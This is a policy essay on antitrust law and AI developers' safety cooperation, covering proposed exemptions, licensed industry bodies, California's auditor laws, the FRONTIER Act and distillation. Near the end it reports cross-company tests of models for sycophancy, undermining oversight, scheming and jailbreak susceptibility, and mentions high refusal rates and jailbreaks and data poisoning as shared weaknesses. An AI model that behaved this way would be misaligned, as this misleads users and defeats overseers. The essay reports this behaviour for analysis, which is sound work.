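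Some contributors objected to a statute because they doubted that Congress would write a good one. One doubted that a single exemption written for every case would be coherent or help competition. Another feared that legislators would act on short-term political considerations and pass rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. The agencies, by contrast, can amend or withdraw their guidance when it stops being useful. A contributor who saw no need for an exemption conceded that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation, but thought this too small a reason to clutter the law with exceptions. This contributor suggested that a standard-setting organisation could do the work instead.

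One specialist rejected even the Chamber's wording of the view that existing principles are enough. The wording seemed to imply that firms could suppress competition as far as safety required, which would leave officials to decide how much lost competition a given gain in safety was worth. The specialist thought agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to do this, and feared that advocates of other social aims would soon seek the same treatment. On this view, guidance should describe safety work that leaves competition intact.

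The panel did not find that a joint slowdown is lawful, so its views do not prove that developers can agree on the pace of development without legal risk. A specialist could reject an exemption because they expected a court to uphold a carefully drafted agreement, or because they expected a court to strike it down and thought that would be right. One contributor instead opposed an exemption because they thought the government should regulate frontier models in advance.

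Two contributors recommended business review letters or their FTC equivalent, advisory opinions. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and the other wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Even these supporters of guidance seem to doubt that the agencies will provide it well.

### Whom guidance leaves free to sue

The flexibility that the panel valued is a drawback for a company planning a project lasting several years, because the official who gives an assurance may soon leave. The Antitrust Division's previous head left in February 2026, Assefi was acting head by April, and Woodward was in charge by September. Legal 500 reports that President Trump had meanwhile nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division. A laboratory that relied on Woodward's remarks would therefore need his successor to agree with him.

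State attorneys general need not agree with any of them, and two cases from 2026 show that they act on their own judgement:

- The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the concert and ticketing company. A group of states carried on with theirs, and in April a federal jury found that the company had broken the law.
- The Department declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery. Twelve state attorneys general challenged it anyway, and in September they obtained a settlement with commitments on film releases and production spending.

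Neither case concerned safety cooperation, and states have tended to disagree with federal enforcers over mergers in particular. But The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* notes that the pattern spans several industries and more than one administration. A state that disliked a federally approved pacing agreement would be just as free to challenge it in court.

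Private plaintiffs have that freedom too, which is the main weakness in the preference for guidance. Mondaq, though broadly sympathetic to the existing framework, accepts that aggressive private litigants may try to punish AI companies for safety measures that regulators would tolerate.

Mondaq also explains that the agencies could not announce an exemption themselves, because Congress has enacted no general exemption for AI safety for them to interpret. By contrast, the FTC's January 2025 policy statement on workers who organise together interpreted an exemption that Congress had already enacted for labour.

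### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, without a replacement or transition period. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) quotes the agencies as saying that the guidelines risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes". The agencies also considered the text out of date on technologies such as AI. Kanter and Khan, who led the two agencies at the time, later said the law is clear enough. That assurance is less convincing because they had withdrawn the document companies used to apply the law.

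Two FTC commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented. Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* quotes Ferguson, who has since become chairman, attributing the withdrawal to "spite and resentment". He strongly objects to an antitrust exemption for AI companies, but he also thinks businesses should be able to learn in advance what enforcers will challenge.

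ICLE considers the agencies' stated reason a misunderstanding. The old safety zones only showed firms and agency staff which collaborations were unlikely to be worth investigating, and gave nobody immunity. A full rule-of-reason inquiry is slow, expensive and hard to predict, so a company benefits from knowing that it probably won't face one.

The agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, and comments closed in May. The submissions included these proposals:

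- ICLE wanted to restore the general zone for firms with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent, and to add one of 25 per cent for research and development, as in the European Union. Collaborations that outgrew the limit would have two years' grace. It also wanted favourable treatment for joint safety standards that remain open to all on equal terms.
- CEI, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, asked for a safe harbour specifically for AI safety and security. It thought that cooperation led by industry would reduce the need for heavier regulation. It also asked the agencies to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement, which they had left in force when they withdrew the guidelines.
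- Mercatus Center asked for greater certainty about four kinds of AI collaboration, including standards and safety testing.

Even ICLE's higher limit would do little to help the leading developers, since three companies with 10 per cent of a market each would together exceed it. A safe harbour defined by the type of safety work, as CEI proposes, would suit them better.

Even these sympathetic proposals would leave most pacing agreements unprotected. ICLE would keep the old exclusion for agreements that are illegal *per se*. CEI adopts a list by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, that would exclude naked agreements on output, price, wages and customers. Developers could argue that their slowdown was part of a wider safety project, but under new guidelines like these they would still have to make that argument in court.

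No replacement had appeared by July. In September, Woodward said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to deal with threats from AI. The Chamber's contributors were still asking for guidance in mid-November. For most of 2026, therefore, companies could not take the middle course that many specialists preferred. They could only apply for a letter about one project or go ahead on their own lawyers' advice.

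### A waiver as a moat

Ferguson gave the best-known version of the argument that the largest developers do not deserve an exemption. Speaking at Georgetown University on 15 September, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while they lobby for new regulation. He argued that such companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and he called the combination of exemption and regulation "moat-digging". He presented this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

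Regulation helps protect large companies from smaller competitors because they can absorb its fixed costs more easily. Suppose every developer has to pay $20 million a year for an outside audit. A company with $20 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of it on the audit, but a company with $40 million spends half. An antitrust exemption would add to that protection by letting the firms that can afford the rules coordinate with one another. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

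Smaller developers have a stake in this. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's plan the latest of several attempts by Silicon Valley's established firms to shape regulation. He objected to rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with those companies and would gain if Washington turned them down, while Anthropic has an interest in approval. These interests don't disprove either man's argument.

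The argument works less well against a waiver that comes without new regulation. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down and nobody else had to, their competitors would have more time to catch up. The columnist in Townhall puts Meta's openly available models only about four months behind the best closed ones, so the leaders could lose their advantage in a six-month joint pause unless Meta paused too. A cartel that restricts output normally fears this kind of outsider, and a slowdown would entrench the companies that joined it only if they could hold outsiders back too.

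They might do so by controlling a standard. AI Central points out that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a class of models can influence when a competitor's model passes. It also discusses Project Glasswing, a consortium Anthropic formed to look for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Its members had exclusive access to a powerful Anthropic model. Keeping a dangerous model within a small group may be prudent, but it also gives the members an advantage. The effect on competition depends on who may join and on what terms, so an authority considering an exemption would need to examine those terms as closely as the safety case.

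A law that binds outsiders is the other way to hold them back, so Ferguson's argument is most persuasive when he objects to the combination. Amodei's later reliance on regulation gives less reason to fear that an exemption would shelter collusion, but the objection about fixed costs still applies. Legislators could weaken that objection by exempting small models, so that a newcomer would face the full cost only as it approached the frontier. The American Conservative would reply that this is just when the newcomer begins to threaten the established firms.

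### Safety talks without a waiver

Opponents of an exemption can still support safety talks. In their *Washington Monthly* essay *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) oppose an exemption, which the essay's introduction calls "a ruse", but support talks under a proper structure "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

Antitrust lawyers largely agree on how to hold such talks under existing law. Mondaq advises companies to define the collaboration narrowly, limit sharing of commercially sensitive information and keep making their own business decisions. It also advises them to set rules on governance and participation, and to check whether the arrangement shuts anyone out. Abbott adds that any limits on access should have a technical or investment-based justification.

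Joint testing could meet these conditions. Several developers might agree on a test for dangerous cyber capabilities, run it separately and publish the method so that Cohere or a start-up could use it. Each would then decide alone what to do about a bad result. Amodei's capability checkpoints would meet most of the conditions, but not the one on independent decisions. Each developer would have promised its rivals that, if its model showed the dangerous ability, it would not proceed without certification. That promise would also make the checkpoints more effective than a shared test.

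### Limits set by public rules

Many opponents of a waiver would accept limits that came from government. The Chamber contributor who wanted regulation in advance thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep the public safe. Even the suing subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They object to companies settling the matter among themselves, which a public rule would not require.

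But Congress has to pass such a rule first. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) expects the Democratic majorities that take over both chambers in January 2027 to shape the debate. Parekh also describes a continuing dispute between Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over China and open-source AI. The president could veto any bill Congress passed, and Ferguson has said that Trump will set the federal government's AI policy. Opponents who would refuse a waiver and wait for legislation should count the delay as a drawback of their position, especially if they accept that the danger is close.

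Until a law passes, each developer can restrain itself without anyone's permission. Parekh reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. Other laboratories could adopt a similar wait immediately, but their senior staff have described the competitive pressure against doing so.

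## The case for industry bodies licensed by the state

The state would license one organisation to write and enforce rules for the whole industry, and would supervise its work. Supporters hope this would avoid the weaknesses of both an antitrust waiver and a statute. A waiver would let rivals agree on safety rules but leave each free to refuse. A statute can bind everyone, but its technical detail may be out of date by the time Congress passes it.

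Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) applies this argument to AI, arguing that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant and that nobody can enforce it. It proposes instead that government supervise a process in which companies and civil society write the standards. The market would reward firms that exceed the minimum, auditors would check compliance, and firms that fall short would face penalties.

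Brookings offers several existing bodies as models, mainly the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes rules to prevent blackouts. It also praises the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an awkward choice because that code contained the ban on competitive bidding that the Supreme Court struck down in 1978.

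Brookings wants safety collaboration that does not affect "prices, output, or competitive intensity", a condition that seems to exclude pacing agreements. The two licences it admires could go further, because a rule the regulator has approved legally binds every firm, even those that did not agree to it.

### The brokers' licence

In the 1930s several thousand small dealers traded securities outside the stock exchanges, too many for the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police by itself. The Maloney Act of 1938, which Congress passed three years after the Supreme Court had struck down the New Deal's industry codes, let the dealers police one another under supervision. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC at the time, compared the government's part in self-regulation to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. In its present form the licence works as follows:

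1. An association applies to the SEC for registration. It must show that it can enforce the securities laws and its own rules, that members have a fair say in choosing its directors, and that its rules do not fix commissions or discriminate unfairly. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.
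2. Firms join. Membership was voluntary at first, but members could deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so few could afford to stay out. Since 1983 Congress has required almost every firm that deals with the public to belong.
3. The association drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Before 1975 a rule took effect unless the SEC objected. Congress then required positive approval for most rules and told the SEC to consider their effect on competition.
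4. The association inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. A member it has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.
5. The SEC inspects the association in turn. It can change the association's rules, remove its officers or cancel its registration.

An AI body with this licence might draft a rule barring developers from using a new model internally until an outside team has tested it. Once the agency approved the rule, it would bind even developers that disliked it, as FINRA's rules bind brokers.

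### The Nasdaq quoting affair

The NASD also owned Nasdaq, the market where many of its members were dealers. Dealers quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and they earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz studied the 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. Quotes for similar shares on the older exchanges used all the eighths.

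The dealers kept the spread at 25 cents or more by avoiding odd eighths. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by the dealers' costs and asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. In a companion study with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz found that dealers in several of the largest shares, including Microsoft, started using odd eighths almost at once. Spreads in those shares fell by nearly half, and the dealers' costs could hardly have changed that much in a day or two.

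In its 1996 report, the SEC concluded that dealers had followed a pricing convention and pressured colleagues who broke it. It blamed the NASD for failing to enforce its own rules and for giving dealers too much influence over how it was run. The dealers had therefore kept up the convention even though they were licensed and supervised. Two academics exposed it using a set of old quotes.

As the NASD's supervisor, the SEC had the power to correct the problems afterwards. It censured the NASD and required it to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. The NASD separated its regulatory staff from the market they oversaw, gave at least half the seats on its boards to people from outside the industry, and put professional staff in charge of discipline. The SEC also made dealers display customers' orders that offered a better price. Michael Barclay and colleagues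 (1999) found that trading costs on Nasdaq then fell by about 30 per cent. The licence also did not protect the dealers from antitrust law. The Justice Department obtained a settlement from 24 firms, and investors recovered about $1 billion in a class action.

FINRA's later record is mixed. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that examiners had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years before it collapsed and had not followed them up properly. But FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which let outsiders judge how well the system works. Using these histories, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found another in the industry within a year.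 Nobody can say whether direct regulation by the SEC would have done better, since there is no comparable group of brokers without a licensed body.

### The electricity licence

Utilities founded NERC without a licence in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern United States, and followed its standards voluntarily for nearly four decades. On 14 August 2003, trees touched power lines in Ohio while faulty alarm software left the local utility's operators unaware of the problem. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force of the two governments found that companies had violated several of NERC's standards, and its first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory.

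In 2005 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify a single reliability organisation for the electricity grid. It had to be independent of the companies that own and run the grid while still giving them a voice. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006. Industry experts draft a standard and the affected groups vote on it, then NERC's independent trustees adopt it and send it to FERC. FERC can approve the standard or return it for more work, but it may not rewrite it. It must give weight to NERC's technical judgement, but not to NERC's view of how a standard would affect competition.

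That last provision partly answers Ferguson's objection that established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. An AI body with the same licence might know best how to test a model for dangerous abilities. But if its test would shut out smaller developers, the regulator would have to judge for itself whether that was justified.

FERC used its powers from the start. In March 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and asked NERC to improve 56 of those 83. Companies that break a standard can face penalties of more than $1 million a day, and Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout in 2008. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a subject it has neglected, as it did in 2014 after gunmen disabled an electrical substation in California.

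The United States has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but such events were rare before the licence too, so this is weak evidence that the licence works. NERC also failed seriously after cold weather shut down power plants in Texas in 2011. Staff of NERC and FERC recommended that generators protect their equipment against freezing, but NERC made this a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 plants froze again, more than 4 million Texan homes and businesses lost power, and the state later counted 246 deaths from the storm. FERC could have ordered a compulsory standard at any time in those ten years, so its supervision failed as well.

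### Two industry bodies without a licence

If an unlicensed body could do as well as a licensed one, the state would have little reason to get involved. Two American industries set up their own safety programmes after disasters within about a decade of each other, and the results differed greatly.

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every utility with a reactor joined. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws largely on interviews and documents. Its title refers to the utility chief executives' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power worldwide. INPO sent teams, which included experienced staff from other plants, to inspect and grade each site about every two years. The chief executives met in private once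 a year and learned one another's grades, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the people whose businesses he was endangering.

Embarrassment did not always make utilities improve. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the company's leaders left. INPO had more influence because utilities knew that the regulator could close a plant. The industry's insurer also required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades.

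Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a reactor runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or two by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and no American reactors remained outside INPO for comparison. INPO's evaluators, like federal inspectors, failed to notice in time that acid was eating through the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. It was almost all the way through when workers found the damage in 2002.

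The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, followed the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to commit to codes on pollution, safety and emergency planning. During the programme's first decade, the association sent no outside inspectors and expelled no company for ignoring the codes.

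In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with companies that had stayed out. They took the toxic releases that chemical plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that, without sanctions, companies could join to improve their reputation while making little effort.

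The programme may have done better on accidents. In a study of American plants from 1988 to 2001, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds. This difference makes sense because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. AI developers might likewise cooperate well to prevent theft of their models, which would hurt them directly, and less well to prevent dangers that fall mainly on the public.

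INPO had inspectors, grades that mattered to executives, an insurer that used the grades and a regulator that could close a plant. Responsible Care had none of these in its first decade. Most American utilities were also regional monopolies at the time, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to another INPO member. No licence can supply that advantage. Frontier AI developers, like the utilities, are few and share the blame for one another's accidents, but they compete for the same customers, as chemical companies do.

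AI developers' joint commitments so far have few of INPO's sanctions. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer, and its director of US policy told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful.

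### What California licenses

Proposals in California and Congress would license outside organisations that check AI developers, not associations of the developers themselves. These "independent verification organisations" would be more like accounting firms than like FINRA, whose members are the brokers it regulates.

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can gain or lose official designation, according to the bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

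Sen. McNerney's office, speaking for the sponsor of SB 813, calls the bill's framework voluntary because no developer has to hire a designated auditor. A developer that hires one gains only a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from the model, the court can consider the audit, but the audit does not decide the case. A good audit may still help a developer win customers, although the companies with the most to hide can choose not to be audited.

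Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025), the attorney general would have appointed private regulatory organisations for renewable three-year terms to set safety standards and certify models. By January 2026 the bill proposed a new state commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final law leaves the work to an existing agency, which must state publicly that it is not endorsing any AI system.

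The California scheme gives developers an advisory role. The agency must convene working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies therefore coordinate on safety at the state's invitation, while the agency makes the decisions.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would require the largest AI developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department. It would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years.

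The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough that the benefits of its models outweighed the risk of catastrophe. The assessment would include models the company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI research model involved in July's attack on Hugging Face. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings before the Under Secretary saw them. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any faults, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate.

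If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary could then suspend work on the model for 45 days under a provisional order, or for a renewable period of 90 days after making a formal finding. The suspension would not require an agreement between rivals, but it would apply only to the developer named in the order. Others with similar models could continue unless the Secretary stopped them too.

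Supporters mainly value the bill's flexibility. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that was also the source of California's bill, wants competing verifiers to improve their methods while government removes verifiers whose work fails in practice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would also rather government license verifiers than write detailed technical standards into law.

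When verifiers compete for clients, a company may choose a lenient one. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

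The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let developers choose their own verifier from those with a licence. It would try to keep verifiers independent by other means, including rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on their independence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This would be a serious penalty, but it might come only after the harm. California lets verifiers accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Neither scheme goes as far as the Gujarat experiment in taking the choice of inspector away from the company.

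The case for licensed industry bodies depends on a capable supervisor. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions, yet gives that office 180 days to write all the main regulations. The SEC and FERC were established agencies with their own staff when they began supervising the NASD and NERC, and both still missed serious failures.

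On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a redraft of the bill, but not its full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the redraft would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from adding their own obligations on audits and incident reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the redraft also covers more safety incidents and adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

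Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants to license the developers themselves by requiring every AI company to obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, her plan would put each company under public supervision separately, and neither would create the body Brookings described, in which developers write common rules. Developers who want to write rules together would still need some other protection from antitrust law.

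### When a state licence gives antitrust immunity

A state government can sometimes protect private parties from federal antitrust law. The law does not forbid a state to restrict competition as a matter of its own policy, and private parties who carry out that policy can share the state's immunity. The Supreme Court held in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) that they are immune only if the state has clearly expressed its policy of restricting competition and actively supervises them in carrying it out.

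The *Midcal* case concerned a California law that made wine merchants sell at prices set by the producers. The state's policy was clear enough, but the scheme had no immunity because the state enforced those prices without examining whether they were reasonable.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court applied the supervision requirement to an official state agency. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. When beauticians and others began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and their suppliers to stop. The board argued that it was part of the state and needed no supervisor. The Court disagreed, holding that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine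 the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the market.

The rule covers licences granted by states. For a body licensed by the federal government, such as FINRA, Congress can grant an exemption explicitly, or the courts may infer one if antitrust law would clash with the regulator's supervision. The Supreme Court inferred one in 1975 for some NASD restrictions on mutual fund sales. The Nasdaq dealers could not rely on an inferred exemption for their quotes, since the SEC had never approved a rule requiring them to avoid odd eighths.

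A state that wanted AI developers to set their own pace would therefore need to do more than appoint them to an official board. Suppose California created a safety board on which engineers from the leading laboratories held most of the seats, and let it delay the release of new models. If the board delayed a start-up's model, the start-up could sue under federal antitrust law. To claim immunity, the board would have to show that the legislature had clearly intended to restrict competition in this way, and that an official with no stake in the industry had reviewed the delay itself and had the power to overturn it. SB 813 creates no such board. If engineers in the bill's working groups agreed to hold back their companies' models, they would have no more protection than competitors who made the same agreement privately.

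## Does legal risk hold back safety cooperation between AI developers?

Supporters of a waiver say that AI developers would cooperate more on safety if they did not fear antitrust suits. Opponents reply that developers can already do the legitimate work, and that some are doing it. Most of the evidence that legal risk deters cooperation comes from the companies or from people who want to change the law, and the evidence against it is a short list of joint projects. There is a longer record of companies warning one another about computer attacks, a practice Congress exempted from antitrust law in 2015.

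### What the companies say about their lawyers

Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", a statement that ICLE quotes. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information responsibly. Anthropic's statement does not show that lawyers stopped any particular project.

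Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes antitrust fear as "a central factor" that deters developers from working together. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model too, and wants to call someone at the rival company. The researcher needs a lawyer's permission, but the answer depends heavily on the facts, and the review takes time that a busy researcher may not have. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and may find the process harder.

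The existing procedures do not suit this kind of call. A company can file a notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act only for a formal joint venture, and two researchers comparing notes do not have one. It could instead ask the DOJ or the FTC for an opinion, but Just Security warns that the answer often takes months, by which time an attacker may have found the same flaw.

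This account of how a company works is believable, but outsiders can check little of it. The Just Security article relies partly on employees who blamed their companies' lawyers in off-the-record meetings. It also quotes a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI that, without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious legal teams would probably not allow significant cooperation between ordinary employees. The companies would benefit from an exemption, and the article was written by people who helped to develop the bill it recommends. Employees may also be told that "legal won't allow it" when the real reason is commercial.

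### Distillation

The best-documented case of hesitation concerns adversarial distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model large numbers of queries and trains its own model on the answers. US companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. Each US company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so it may miss a campaign that spreads its queries across several services. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests that companies could compare account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, which are coded so that companies can find matching prompts without seeing the text.

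Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. According to ICLE's summary of the report, the companies were still unsure what they could lawfully share and indicated that clearer rules would lead to more cooperation.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, later testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. This is an awkward admission, because the Forum exists to make such discussions possible. That makes it more believable, although it also helps the case for an exemption.

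Just Security overstates the problem when it describes US companies as not collaborating to stop distillation. They have shared some information about it but, according to Meserole, have not worked out a joint response. Lawyers have good reason to treat a joint response as riskier than sharing information. Comparing signs of an attack involves mostly technical data. A joint response might require competitors to refuse the same customers, which a court could view as a boycott, or to restrict the release of their models together, which a court could view as a limit on output.

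Distillation is a better test than most safety work of whether legal fear holds back cooperation, because all the companies lose when someone copies their models. They have less competitive reason to withhold information about distillation than about a useful safety technique. Legal fear is therefore a likely explanation for the lack of discussion between them, though they may also be reluctant to show competitors data about their customers.

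The effect of this hesitation is unknown. Meserole testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in cyber capabilities, where the gap between closed models and openly downloadable ones narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither comparison shows how much of the lead the companies would have kept if they had been free to cooperate.

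In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which responds to the distillation problem but covers much more. The bill would protect companies that share information or help one another to address six kinds of risk, including theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran and a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or disable AI. It would also protect companies that jointly delay development or release to address those risks, provided they notify the DOJ first. To rely on the protection in court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk.

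The experience with distillation supports the part of the bill on sharing information. It is less relevant to the part on joint delays, which is based on the argument that a court might treat developers who agree to a delay as a cartel.

### What developers have done without a waiver

The Forum had a mandate to set up information-sharing when it launched in July 2023. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that it covers:

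- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from;
- threats, including information about who is attacking and how;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary. In its *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Outsiders cannot easily verify this or tell how much each company contributes. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement was not public, so it was unclear whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

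The companies signed the agreement 20 months after the Forum's launch. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent about a year working on the scope with members' experts and lawyers. Legal caution may have slowed them down, but six large companies could also have needed a year to settle the technical details. The agreement does not disprove the Institute for Law & AI's prediction about ordinary employees, since a formal channel for defined categories of information does not give them permission to call a competitor.

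Meserole (2026) lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the smaller developers are not members, so the Forum's record shows only how companies with large legal departments can cooperate on safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more closely in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for tendencies such as flattering users, assisting misuse and undermining human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test the models' own behaviour.

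Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Both companies published unflattering facts about a competitor's products and their own, and the results gave each company specific faults to work on.

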